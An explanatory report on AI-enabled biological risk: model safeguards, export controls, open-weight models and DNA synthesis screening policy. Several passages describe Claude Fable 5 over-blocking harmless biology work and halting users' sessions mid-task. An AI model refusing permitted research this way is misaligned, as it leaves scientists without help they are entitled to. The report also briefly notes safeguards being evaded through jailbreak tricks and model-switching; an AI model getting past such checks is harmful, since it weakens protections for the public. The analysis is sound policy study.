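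Of these layers, only the model's own training would hinder a thief who copied the weights and ran the model elsewhere. Anthropic's plans for ASL-3 included requiring more than one person to authorise access to the weights, and planting fake weights to expose intruders. But in May 2025, the company excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 must stop. It reasoned that a trick that worked on the public version was more likely than theft to give large numbers of people an unguarded model.

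HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company has since postponed training its next generation of models from November 2026 to January 2027, partly to protect the models' weights better. The delay is not specific to biology.

A dangerous request that looks like honest research may get past every layer of safeguards, so adding layers may help less than simple multiplication suggests. Three layers that each missed one dangerous request in ten would together miss only one in 1,000 if their mistakes were unrelated. In three of the five cases in Anthropic's September report on misuse, the classifiers mostly let the work through. Heidecke told Axios in 2025 that even one failure in 100,000 would be too many and that OpenAI needed "near perfection".

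### The cost to biologists

Much legitimate research resembles the dangerous work that filters are meant to block. In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) points out that scientists have to grow the pathogen to develop a live vaccine, and that researchers derived the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxins in snake venom.

At launch, Anthropic's Fable 5 blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a weaker Claude model. TheZvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* called the range of affected questions "sometimes comically" broad. Some users' sessions stopped in the middle of harmless tasks.

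In August Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and reported that about 85% fewer biology questions were going to the weaker model. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 40% fewer biology blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Together, the two figures would mean that 100 blocks at the launch had become 15 by August and nine by November. This estimate is rough because Anthropic measured different models and perhaps different mixes of users.

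Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable 5.2 are as robust as those on Fable 5.1. If so, about four in ten of the earlier model's biology blocks added no protection. That figure doesn't measure the share of biology questions that Fable still blocks, or how often it answers a dangerous one.

Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks. Claude Opus 5 answers those requests instead, so users usually lose some quality and convenience. A scientist who needs the stronger model can apply for verification, though a drug company will presumably find that easier than a student.

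Other companies' models have the same problem. Marshall and colleagues describe a study of 32 language models, OR-Bench, which found that models that blocked more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. In their own work for SecureBio, they report that some models freely give high-risk biological information while others refuse harmless scientific requests.

BioTIER, a benchmark by Marshall and colleagues, is meant to help companies decide more precisely which biology questions their models should answer, and for whom. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts. A model should refuse 249 of them for almost everyone, answer 149 only for verified researchers, and answer the other 144 for anybody. Marshall and colleagues argue that only a tiny fraction of biology needs the strictest limits. A company that adopted their approach would still have to verify researchers,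 but far fewer people would need to apply.

### Is biology the template for other safeguards?

Anthropic took its idea of safety levels from biology laboratories. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains the company's policy as a set of "if-then" commitments, and its example of the "if" is a model that could help create dangerous weapons through biology. Biology was also where Anthropic first tightened safeguards because it could no longer rule out a danger. OpenAI applied the same reasoning to hacking in August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a new model.

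However, OpenAI devised its levels for other risks as well as biology. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023 applied the same scale to cybersecurity, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. Cybersecurity has also served as a model for biology. Amodei said in June 2026 that the industry had "the benefit of seeing the window turn on for cyber", and that the sciences would need trusted access too.

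It is harder to tell whether biology has received more than its share of effort, because outsiders don't have a breakdown of the companies' spending. Two of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy concern chemical and biological weapons. But the company attaches its most ambitious plans, such as research into protection against the world's best-resourced attackers, to the threshold for automating AI research. The Mythos 5.1 system card, about 210 pages long, has 16 pages on tests for chemical and biological weapons, 14 on cybersecurity and 49 on whether the model behaves as its developers intend. Page counts are a crude measure of effort, since a laboratory trial that takes a year may be reported in one paragraph.

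In 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks but kept biology. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, TheZvi found the company's argument for removing persuasion "entirely unpersuasive".

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* questions the priority given to both biology and hacking. It argues that misuse in either area is relatively low-stakes when a model runs on the company's own computers, because small-scale misuse will probably be discovered before large-scale misuse, and the company can then withdraw the model. This argument is weaker for biology than for hacking, because the first misuse of a contagious agent that anyone notices could already be an epidemic, which withdrawing the model would not end.

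Ordinary users face tighter restrictions in biology than in cybersecurity. Fable 5.2's classifiers block high-risk cybersecurity tasks, such as writing code to exploit a weakness, but they block most research tasks in biology. Anthropic can defend that difference by pointing to the number of people an epidemic could kill, but the defence depends on how much Fable would help an attacker, which tests have not established.

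### Who checks the companies?

At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Outside experts help to test the models. METR, Frontier Design and the UK government's AI testing institute tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release. But Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of its risk report only if the report covers a model capable of automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to oversee the company, asks for a review. A doubtful decision on CB-2 doesn't by itself require one.

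Readers can't easily compare the companies' tests. Gupta and colleagues cite STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, whose developers found that no model report met all its criteria. An outside reviewer would face some of the same uncertainty as the company, because "you can't test biology end to end", as Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biology at RAND, told the Financial Times. But the reviewer would have less reason to resolve that uncertainty in the company's favour.

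The companies also write the rules that they judge themselves by. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February and July 2026. In February, it dropped its earlier commitment to reduce its own models' risks to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. OpenAI said in 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system, according to steamdeveloper.pages.dev's *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025).

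Both positions make some sense for a company in a race, since a pause by one developer does little good if attackers can use another's model. But they also mean that safeguards could weaken just as dangerous models become more common. Anthropic's board must approve changes to its policy, and the company publishes them, so outsiders can at least see what has changed. Legal duties in California and the European Union now add some pressure, and OpenAI (2026) has published a separate framework explaining how its practices meet them.

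A company's safeguards may not cover everyone who uses its models. The Next Web reports that Anthropic ran 133 million chats with contractors while its bioweapon filters were off. In its filing to go public, Anthropic acknowledged that its safeguards could become outdated, fail or be bypassed, according to 72news.ru's *Anthropic заявила об угрозе существованию человечества из-за ИИ* (2026).

Even flawless safeguards would prevent misuse only of the models that have them. The platform in the chikungunya case got around Claude's refusals by switching to other companies' models. No company can enforce its policies on open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

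## How does biology enter the case for chip export controls?

A company's safeguards apply only to its own models, but a government can influence what other developers can build, for example by limiting their supply of the specialised chips used to train AI systems. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its most powerful AI chips to China, and it also restricts exports of the machines that make them. Amodei has argued for strict controls since 2023, mainly because he fears what the Chinese government would do with powerful AI. He usually cites biological weapons as a supporting reason, and he didn't mention them in his best-known essay on export controls.

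### The testimony and the DeepSeek essay

After Amodei warned senators about biological risks in July 2023, the first of his three requests was to secure the AI supply chain, including chipmaking machines, chips and finished models. He included models because he regarded their theft or uncontrolled release as a kind of export. He wanted strict cybersecurity rules for every company developing advanced models, including his own.

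One purpose was to keep the technology away from "bad actors", who he feared could build their own AI, steal a model or adapt an open one. That phrase covers both terrorists and hostile states, but chip controls affect them very differently. A terrorist group is unlikely to buy thousands of chips and train its own model, and would more plausibly use one that somebody else had trained.

Amodei also gave a less direct reason for the controls, which is that a secure lead would give the United States "enough breathing room" to impose strict rules on its own companies without falling behind. He accepted that such rules might slow AI development substantially. On this reasoning, chip controls reduce the biological risk from American models because they make it easier for the United States to regulate those models.

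By January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a model that came close to American ones at a lower cost. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued that building AI better than almost all people at almost everything would take millions of chips and would probably happen in 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many chips, it might put more of its talent and money into military uses than the United States did, and take a commanding lead. If it couldn't, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. He wrote in a footnote that the goal was to prevent military dominance, not to deny China the benefits of AI in medicine. His argument doesn't depend on AI helping anyone make a biological weapon.

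Biology came up again soon afterwards in Amodei's interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast. He said opponents of American AI laws, including laws against misuse for biological attacks, were right that China would jump ahead if the United States simply slowed down. He suggested that with a two-year lead, American companies could spend six months making their models safe and still be ahead. He thought export controls were the best way to get such a lead, but admitted the plan might be futile.

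### DeepSeek's answers about biological weapons

Amodei also told ChinaTalk that Anthropic tests whether models will give out information about biological weapons that is hard to find on Google or in textbooks, and that DeepSeek's model had done worse than basically any other. He said it had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever". He didn't think the models of the time were really dangerous in this way, but said they might be later that year or the next. He used the result to urge DeepSeek's engineers to take safety seriously, not to argue for restricting chips.

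Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, told a House committee in June 2025 that AI was "a proliferation problem as much as a great power competition problem" (Clark, 2025, *Testimony of Jack Clark*). He said that DeepSeek's models had the same potential for misuse as American ones but lacked their protections, and he asked Congress to control the spread of powerful AI by strengthening chip controls. This is the closest Anthropic has come to giving misuse as much weight as rivalry between states.

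The test results support his argument less well than they seem to. An updated version of R1 refused only four of 24 questions about biological weapons that experts had rated as concerning. Two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12. Representative Haley Stevens later summarised this as Claude "consistently" refusing such requests, but Claude had refused only about half. (Clark didn't say whether Anthropic's classifiers would have blocked more.)

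DeepSeek's model was also less able to give dangerous help. Clark reported that the updated R1 scored about 22 out of 100 on a set of tests about designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens, compared with about 50 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and over 80 for Claude Sonnet 4. The one exception was the hardest questions in a test about biological weapons, where R1 did better than the newest Claude models. In *Questions for the Record*, his written answers to the committee that September, Clark (2025) concluded that the R1 models could not create "materially new national security risks".

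Stevens had asked Clark what Congress should do about foreign models without safeguards. He suggested denying DeepSeek the computing infrastructure it needed to overtake American companies, and giving the government more capacity to test foreign models. Having fewer chips might make DeepSeek's next model less capable without making it refuse more questions.

### A secondary concern

Anthropic also testified to the Senate in December 2025. Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor within American control that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap in AI.

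The following month, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei discussed biological weapons and chip controls separately. He proposed countering biological weapons with safeguards on models, legislation and better defences against disease. He first proposed chip controls in the next chapter, about governments that might use AI to seize power, and called them perhaps the most important single action available.

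Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, is also mainly about repression and military power, but biology is among its reasons for worrying about a close race. According to the paper, only three of 13 leading Chinese AI developers had published any safety test results as of the previous year, and none had published results for CBRN weapons. The updated R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Those requests weren't limited to biology, but an independent assessment also found that Kimi K2.5, a newer Chinese model, refused CBRN requests far less often than leading American models.

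Amodei set out his priorities most clearly in a post on Anthropic's website on 27 July 2026. His "primary concern" was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful models and use them for conquest or repression. His "secondary concern" was misuse for cyberattacks or biological attacks, together with models that don't behave as their developers intend. He wrote that chip controls address the danger from governments directly and misuse only "indirectly". He thought the best way to prevent misuse was to test models before release.

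Altman and Hassabis don't seem to have argued for chip controls on biological grounds. The joint letter on biological weapons that they signed with Amodei in June mainly concerned sales of DNA, and Hassabis's proposal in July relied on testing models. But they didn't necessarily oppose the controls. Phenomenal World (2025) reports that when the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI strategy in March 2025, no major technology company suggested giving China access to leading American AI hardware.

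Altman shares Anthropic's worry about open-weight models that are good at biology, and he raised it in April 2026. But three months later, OpenAI backed a letter against broad limits on open-weight models.

### American policy since 2022

The first controls, in 2022, restricted chips that combined high computing power with fast data exchange between chips. Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, then sold China the H800, which exchanged data more slowly and so stayed within the rules. The government closed that loophole in 2023.

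Since then the United States has loosened some restrictions. In 2025 it decided to license exports of the H20, a chip better suited to running models than training them. Clark objected that Chinese companies lacked the kind of fast memory the chip had. In January 2026 the United States moved to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). Amodei compared this to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, though Semafor noted that Nvidia was by then a major investor in Anthropic.

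The result in 2026 has been a partial ban. In May, Anthropic still described the controls on the most capable chips as tight, and in July Amodei was still asking the government to stop selling powerful chips to China and to crack down on smuggling. According to Phenomenal World, some supporters of a hard line explained the earlier easing as an attempt to win concessions in trade talks. If they were right, officials were bargaining with chips, which is hard to reconcile with believing that each sale makes a biological attack more likely.

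### From fewer chips to fewer attacks

The biological argument for chip controls has four steps:

- Export controls leave Chinese developers with fewer chips.
- With fewer chips, they build weaker models, or equally good models later.
- Fewer capable models without safeguards are then available to the public.
- Fewer people can therefore use AI to make a biological weapon.

There is good evidence that the controls reduce the supply of chips, at least in very large quantities. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 advanced chips in early 2025, some of them probably smuggled. But Amodei pointed out that the controls were never meant to stop purchases of that size. He thought a buyer could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion. China can't easily make up the shortfall with its own chips. Anthropic cites a projection that Huawei, a leading Chinese chipmaker, would produce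 only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

It is less clear how long a shortage of chips delays a model. In early 2025 Amodei guessed that the amount of computing needed to reach a given level of ability was falling by about three quarters each year. If that is right, and chips are the only constraint, a developer with a quarter of the leader's chips should reach the same level a year later, and one with a tenth should reach it about 20 months later.

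The real delays have been shorter. Clark wrote that R1 temporarily cut the American lead from 18 months to six. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best models. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the UK government's AI testing institute found a gap of a few months in cybersecurity. Neither estimate is specifically about biology.

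One reason for the short lag is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. This takes much less computing power than training from scratch, and Amodei believes it can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones. He therefore wants the government to stop large-scale distillation as well as chip sales. Supporters of the controls can also reply that the lag would be shorter without the controls. Anthropic thinks closing the loopholes in the controls and preventing distillation could give American models a lead of 12 to 24 months.

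Even a lead that long would do less for biological safety than for military power. Military advantage depends on how far one side is ahead of the other, but a model becomes dangerous in biology once it reaches a certain level of ability, however much better other models are by then. Suppose an American model reached that level in January 2027. An open-weight model, which anyone could download, would reach it in May 2027 if it were four months behind, or in January 2029 if it were 24 months behind. Governments could use the extra 20 months to strengthen other defences, but otherwise the delay would only postpone the danger.

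Falling costs would also make the delay harder to maintain. If reaching the dangerous level took 100,000 chips at first, it would take about 1,600 three years later if costs fell at the rate Amodei guessed, far fewer than DeepSeek had in 2025.

The controls also leave out many possible sources of unguarded models. They restrict developers in China, but American companies can publish open-weight models too, and Amodei wrote that a model's country of origin makes no difference to the risk of misuse. The controls give Chinese developers no reason to add safeguards and could discourage them from doing so. Amodei reported that classifiers account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models, and a developer short of chips may be less willing to accept that added cost.

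Attackers don't need many chips, because running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one, and they can run it in any country. Some biological design tools are also small enough to train without the huge supplies of chips that the controls are meant to block. The controls would therefore do most to delay large, general models, which are the most likely to help a novice.

Amodei's argument about breathing room avoids several of these problems because it is about American models. But it works only if the United States uses its lead to make those models safer. Three years after his Senate testimony, Amodei was still asking for compulsory tests, and in his June 2026 essay he listed chip controls among measures that kept options open but were "not enough". American companies also race each other. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to reduce its models' risks regardless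 of what its rivals did, it was worried about competitors outside China as well as Chinese ones.

### Would the controls backfire?

Nvidia argues that if American companies sell fewer chips to China, Chinese customers will buy more from Huawei, which will then improve faster. When ChinaTalk put this to Amodei, he agreed that China would probably catch up in chipmaking over 10 to 15 years. But he expected the critical period for AI to come in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest, so he considered a longer timescale almost irrelevant.

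This answer works better for military power than for biology. A few years' lead could be decisive militarily if, as Amodei believes, the leader can use its AI to build still better AI. But a lead in chips would not make biological misuse impossible, however long it lasted.

Another objection is that a shortage of chips pushes engineers to use them more efficiently. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress, because engineers there were finding ways to do more with less computing power. Anthropic replies that finding such methods takes many experiments, which require chips, so the side with more chips should find more of them.

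Anthropic may be right about who stays ahead, but the objection is more serious for biology. If a chip shortage led Chinese engineers to discover and publish more efficient training methods, developers everywhere could reach a dangerous level of ability with fewer chips. American companies make similar discoveries without a shortage, so it is hard to know how much the controls add to this risk.

### Open-weight models

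The dispute over open-weight models, which anyone can download, intensified in July 2026 after reports that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese ones. On 24 July, 25 companies published a letter urging policymakers to avoid premature restrictions, according to The State of AI. The letter soon had more than 50 supporters. eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests* (2026) reported that they included Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, and later OpenAI.

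Anthropic didn't sign, and some people accused it of wanting to ban open-weight models to protect its business. Amodei replied in a post on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated such a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using them would not prevent biological attacks, because attackers were unlikely to be legitimate businesses.

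Amodei disagreed with the letter's claims that open models necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. The second claim is plausible for software, where many people can use the same model to find and repair flaws. He feared that attackers would gain more in biology, because building defences would take years even in the best case.

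In early 2025 he had told ChinaTalk that whether a model was open or closed was mostly "a red herring", and that its power was what mattered. The two positions are compatible, because he thought the models of that time were too weak to be dangerous either way. As models improve, who can download them matters more.

Amodei wants mandatory tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to settle whether open models pose an extra risk. Tests can show what a model can do and how easily someone can remove its safeguards, but not whether attackers or defenders would gain more from its release, which also depends on vaccines, laboratories and how many people want to carry out an attack.

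Mandatory testing could also have nearly the same effect as a ban. If a model has dangerous biological abilities and nobody can make its safeguards permanent, a government with the power to block unsafe releases would have to keep it closed. Clark had already asked in 2025 for export restrictions on "certain model weights", which might have a similar effect, since publishing weights online makes them available abroad. Both proposals could stop the release of the most capable open-weight models without banning the whole category. Amodei did mention research by Anthropic and another company, AE Studio, that might make open models safer.

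*Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies and won't stop sophisticated attackers from getting advanced capabilities. It also notes that professionals use open models for legitimate work, such as analysing sensitive data. But Amodei's biological argument was originally about unsophisticated attackers, and restrictions might still stop some of them.

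Tests in the United States alone would not stop a Chinese developer from publishing a dangerous model. Amodei acknowledged that testing would have to be global and include China, and thought this might be possible because China also has reason to fear biological attacks. Anthropic believes China is most likely to cooperate if the United States has a large lead. A Chinese official might reasonably ask why China should accept American safety tests while the United States tries to hold back its AI industry.

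## Why do AI companies campaign for DNA synthesis screening?

Chip controls and safeguards on AI models do little to stop an attacker who already has a capable open-weight model. Checks on DNA orders might still stop him, because a digital genetic sequence can't infect anyone until somebody makes the molecule. Most laboratories order their DNA from specialist companies, which make it and ship it within days. In DNA synthesis screening, the seller checks the order and the customer's identity before shipping. In June 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies asked Congress to make this screening compulsory.

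### How a seller checks an order

An order for DNA is a string of letters, each standing for one of four chemical units called nucleotides. The seller's software compares the string with a database of sequences of concern. It also searches general collections of genetic data for the known organism that the order most resembles. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (2026), a history by RAND researchers Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, US guidance from 2010 also advised sellers to work out which protein the DNA would produce and check that, because different strings can encode the same protein.

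A harmless order can produce a match because related organisms share many genes. The virus in the smallpox vaccine, for example, is a relative of the smallpox virus. A human expert therefore reviews the matches. Under the rules of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which five manufacturers founded in 2009, the expert can accept the order, accept it after further checks on the customer, or reject it.

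The consortium's members ask every customer for an institution, an address and contact details, and check names against national databases. Anyone who orders a regulated sequence must also explain what it is for, and the company verifies the customer independently. Since 2017 members have promised to supply DNA from regulated pathogens only to genuine laboratories, universities and companies doing legitimate research. If a seller still has doubts, the 2010 guidance recommends calling the FBI.

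Finally, the seller keeps records of the order and the checks for eight years, which is how long US prosecutors have to charge someone with possessing a biological agent for no peaceful purpose. The records let investigators trace a dangerous sequence back to its buyer. They can also reveal a threat spread across several orders that didn't look suspicious individually.

The shorter the stretch of DNA that a seller looks for, the more often it turns up in harmless organisms, and each false alarm takes up an expert's time. In 2010 the government wanted sellers to be able to detect sequences of concern as short as 200 nucleotides. By 2020 most of the people it consulted favoured 40 to 50. Cost has always discouraged stricter screening. In 2009 two large manufacturers proposed dropping the human reviewers and checking orders automatically against a prepared list. Critics objected that this would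 catch less, and the companies withdrew the plan within months.

### A check that works for any AI model

Mehta and Hopkins (2026) argue in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that AI now affects nearly every step towards a biological weapon, but that synthesis is still the main point where someone can intercept misuse. A DNA seller can screen a sequence without knowing whether it came from Claude, an open-weight model, a biological design tool or a published paper. Switching to a more permissive chatbot, as the platform in the chikungunya case did, therefore doesn't affect this screening.

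Screening appeals to AI companies because it could offset the risk their models add. Suppose again, using invented numbers, that an attacker has about a one in 1,100 chance of success, and that an AI assistant raises it fivefold, to about one in 220. If screening then stops nine in ten of the attackers who would otherwise have obtained their materials, the chance falls to about one in 2,200, lower than before AI. The experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in 2025 similarly judged that compulsory screening and safeguards on AI models would together undo most of the risk AI added.

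The calculation depends on the attacker needing made-to-order DNA. The best-known attackers, the Rajneeshee cult, Aum Shinrikyo and the sender of the anthrax letters, all worked with organisms that already existed, so no DNA seller could have stopped them. Epstein and colleagues note that some biosecurity specialists have long objected that there are many other ways to obtain a pathogen and that ordering DNA is only the start of a complicated process.

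Screening matters more for viruses that are hard to find, such as smallpox, which no longer circulates, and for newly designed ones. Scientists showed long before chatbots that synthetic DNA could replace a natural sample. A team in New York state made infectious poliovirus that way in 2002, and a Canadian team published its synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox, in 2018. AI adds to this old worry, but there would be reason to screen DNA orders even if AI turned out to give attackers little help.

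The customer check is also suited to stopping the kind of attacker Amodei described in January 2026, a loner with no institution behind him. He should fail it even if nobody recognises the sequence as dangerous. The scientists in Anthropic's September report might well pass, since several had established laboratories, and a state programme can avoid the check by making its own DNA.

### The letter of June 2026

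The open letter to Congress came out late on 3 June, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). Its main organisers were two American think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI). Amodei, Altman and Hassabis signed it, as did Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology counted 69 signatories in a newsletter that week (NSCEB, 2026), and nearly 60 more people have signed since.

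They include David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hassabis, former national security officials, and the chief executives of two companies that make DNA, Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies. The full text, FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), contains four requests:

- Companies that sell synthetic DNA, or the machines that make it, should have to check requests for sequences of concern and verify customers before shipping.
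- Sellers should keep records of orders and sequences, so that investigators can trace a threat that gets past the first check.
- Congress should pass a law "this session".
- States should consider rules of their own, based on existing federal and industry guidelines so that their laws don't conflict.

The signatories asked nothing of AI developers.

Press coverage made the letter's warning sound stronger than it was. According to the headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez's *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (2026), the executives warned that AI was making biological weapons too easy to design and create. The signatories wrote that AI systems outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures. But they called the evidence about what this means for present threats "genuinely mixed", and wrote only of "a real possibility" that the knowledge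 barriers would meaningfully erode.

They added that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI". This explains how Kevin Esvelt, who thinks a biological attack could bring down civilisation, could sign the same letter as Drew Endy, who thinks today's chatbots add relatively little risk. Sayash Kapoor, co-author of the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*, signed too. Such broad support is good evidence that screening is sensible, but it also means we can infer little from an executive's signature about how much they worry about AI and biology.

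AI companies joined this campaign late, when most of the arguments for screening were already twenty years old. The Harvard biologist George Church proposed in 2004 that sellers of synthetic DNA check every order. Two years later, a journalist for *The Guardian* bought a small fragment of smallpox DNA by post, after consulting scientists to make it as harmless as possible. That same year, a US government advisory board recommended that federally funded scientists buy only from companies that screen. None of the three requests Amodei made to the Senate in July 2023 was about DNA. In his January 2026 essay, he supported compulsory screening in addition to safeguards on AI models. By June, the executives had a bill to support.

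### From the 2024 framework to NSTM-6

The US government linked DNA screening to AI before the companies campaigned for it. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to write screening rules. OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, released in April 2024, presented the rules as a way to manage the risks of AI and gain its benefits for biology.

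Under the framework, scientists with federal money for life sciences research could buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screened. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes how the rules were to tighten in two stages. From April 2025, sellers would look for sequences of 200 nucleotides or more from officially listed agents. From October 2026, they would look for stretches of 50 nucleotides, and for sequences known to make an organism harmful even if the organism was not listed.

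President Trump withdrew Biden's AI order after taking office. On 5 May 2025 he signed Executive Order 14292, which gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework. He wanted to strengthen enforcement and to cover research without federal funding, which makes up an estimated 25% of human pathogen research in the United States.

In *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292*, compiled for a consortium of engineering biologists, Mackelprang (2025) recommended that grant recipients buy only from sellers whose screening had passed an independent test. But the government missed its August 2025 deadline for new rules, and for more than a year it was unclear which rules applied. Epstein and colleagues described the earlier requirements as countermanded. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, still expected sellers to start judging sequences by their function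 on 13 October 2026, and complained that the government had not issued the guidance it had promised on how to do it.

The White House published a replacement, NSTM-6, on 5 November 2026, and it takes full effect in October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the policy's main rules. Anyone with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must verify customers, report flagged orders, keep records for at least eight years, and screen orders of 50 or more nucleotides.

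Suppliers must use screening systems verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency. NIST will also maintain the list of sequences of concern and test suppliers by posing as an attacker. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers largely vouched for themselves. This is probably the most important change in the new policy. Mehta and Hopkins warn that without reliable ways to measure what a screening tool detects, companies could follow every rule and add little security.

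The policy also adds a rule for benchtop synthesisers, whose sale the 2024 framework covered. The machine itself must now block any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline work. A buyer who breaks the rules can immediately lose federal funding and be ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

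All of these penalties depend on federal money, so private companies, privately funded laboratories and individuals can still buy from any supplier. The loner in Amodei's warnings is unlikely to have a federal grant, so NSTM-6 affects him only if his supplier also screens private customers. Many suppliers probably will, since running one system for everybody is simpler than running two. But they don't have to, and a company with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening at all.

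The policy is also easier to undo than a law, because a future president can revise it. And NIST will do its part only if it has the funding. Mehta and Hopkins report that cuts to staff and budgets have already stalled biosecurity work at the US health department.

### Two bills in Congress

The law that the AI executives asked for would apply to every seller. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, on 29 January 2026. Klobuchar sat on the panel that heard Amodei's testimony in 2023.

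| | 2024 framework | NSTM-6 | S. 3741 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Buyers with federal life sciences funding | Buyers with federal life sciences funding | All companies selling synthetic DNA, RNA or synthesis machines to people in the United States |
| Shortest sequence screened | 200 nucleotides, then 50 | 50 nucleotides | For the Commerce Department to decide |
| Who checks the screening | Mostly the sellers | NIST | Auditors, with surprise tests |
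| Penalty | Loss of funding | Loss of funding for up to five years | Up to $500,000 for a person, $750,000 for a company |

S. 3741 would give the Commerce Department a year to write the rules and require it to review them at least every two years. Sellers would submit information about worrying orders to a shared system that protects customers' privacy, so officials could notice patterns across companies. Universities with a good record could get a faster review, and the department could exempt plainly harmless products.

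The letter's signatories wanted compulsory records, but the bill as introduced has no explicit duty to keep them. The executives support the bill because of AI, yet its text never mentions artificial intelligence. It refers instead to gene synthesis becoming more accessible and to the growing ability to design new sequences. It describes screening as a "stopgap" while the government works out a wider biosecurity strategy. *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026), from Cotton's office, presents the bill as a way to keep American inventions out of the wrong hands without holding back the industry.

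The stated purpose of the House bill, H.R. 10197, is to improve the security of DNA synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce". According to *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) by PolicySoup, a legislative tracker, the bill was introduced on 31 August and sent to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. It is probably the bill by August Pfluger, a Republican, and Chrissy Houlahan, a Democrat, that ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* calls narrower than the Senate's. The Senate bill, S. 3741, also orders a review of every federal power over biosecurity and a programme for testing new kinds of regulation.

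The Nuclear Threat Initiative sees strengths in both bills and wants Congress to merge them. It wants the combined law to cover sales to foreign customers, whereas S. 3741 applies only to companies that sell to people in the United States. It also wants NIST to test screening systems against AI-designed sequences.

Neither bill seems to have passed either chamber by December 2026, so the executives' request for a law "this session" has almost certainly failed. The Nuclear Threat Initiative was by then aiming for a law early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills that haven't passed before it begins lapse, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

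Congress made some progress on technical standards in July, when the House passed H.R. 3029, a separate bill on NIST's work on them. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee welcomed the bill's passage in *Chairman Babin Applauds House Passage of Bipartisan Biosecurity and Geothermal Legislation*. Legislators in New York and California have proposed state screening laws. In The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, a signatory of the June letter credited California for acting but thought that differing state rules would be hard to administer and easy to avoid.

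### Suppliers in other countries

An American law would not apply to many of the world's DNA sellers. ChinaTalk reports that companies with about 80% of global synthesis capacity already screen voluntarily. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) found that only a small fraction of more than 700 known providers have screening that outsiders can identify, though some may screen without announcing it. Both can be true if a few large companies make most of the DNA. But an attacker needs only one seller, so the number of companies that don't screen matters more than their share of the market.

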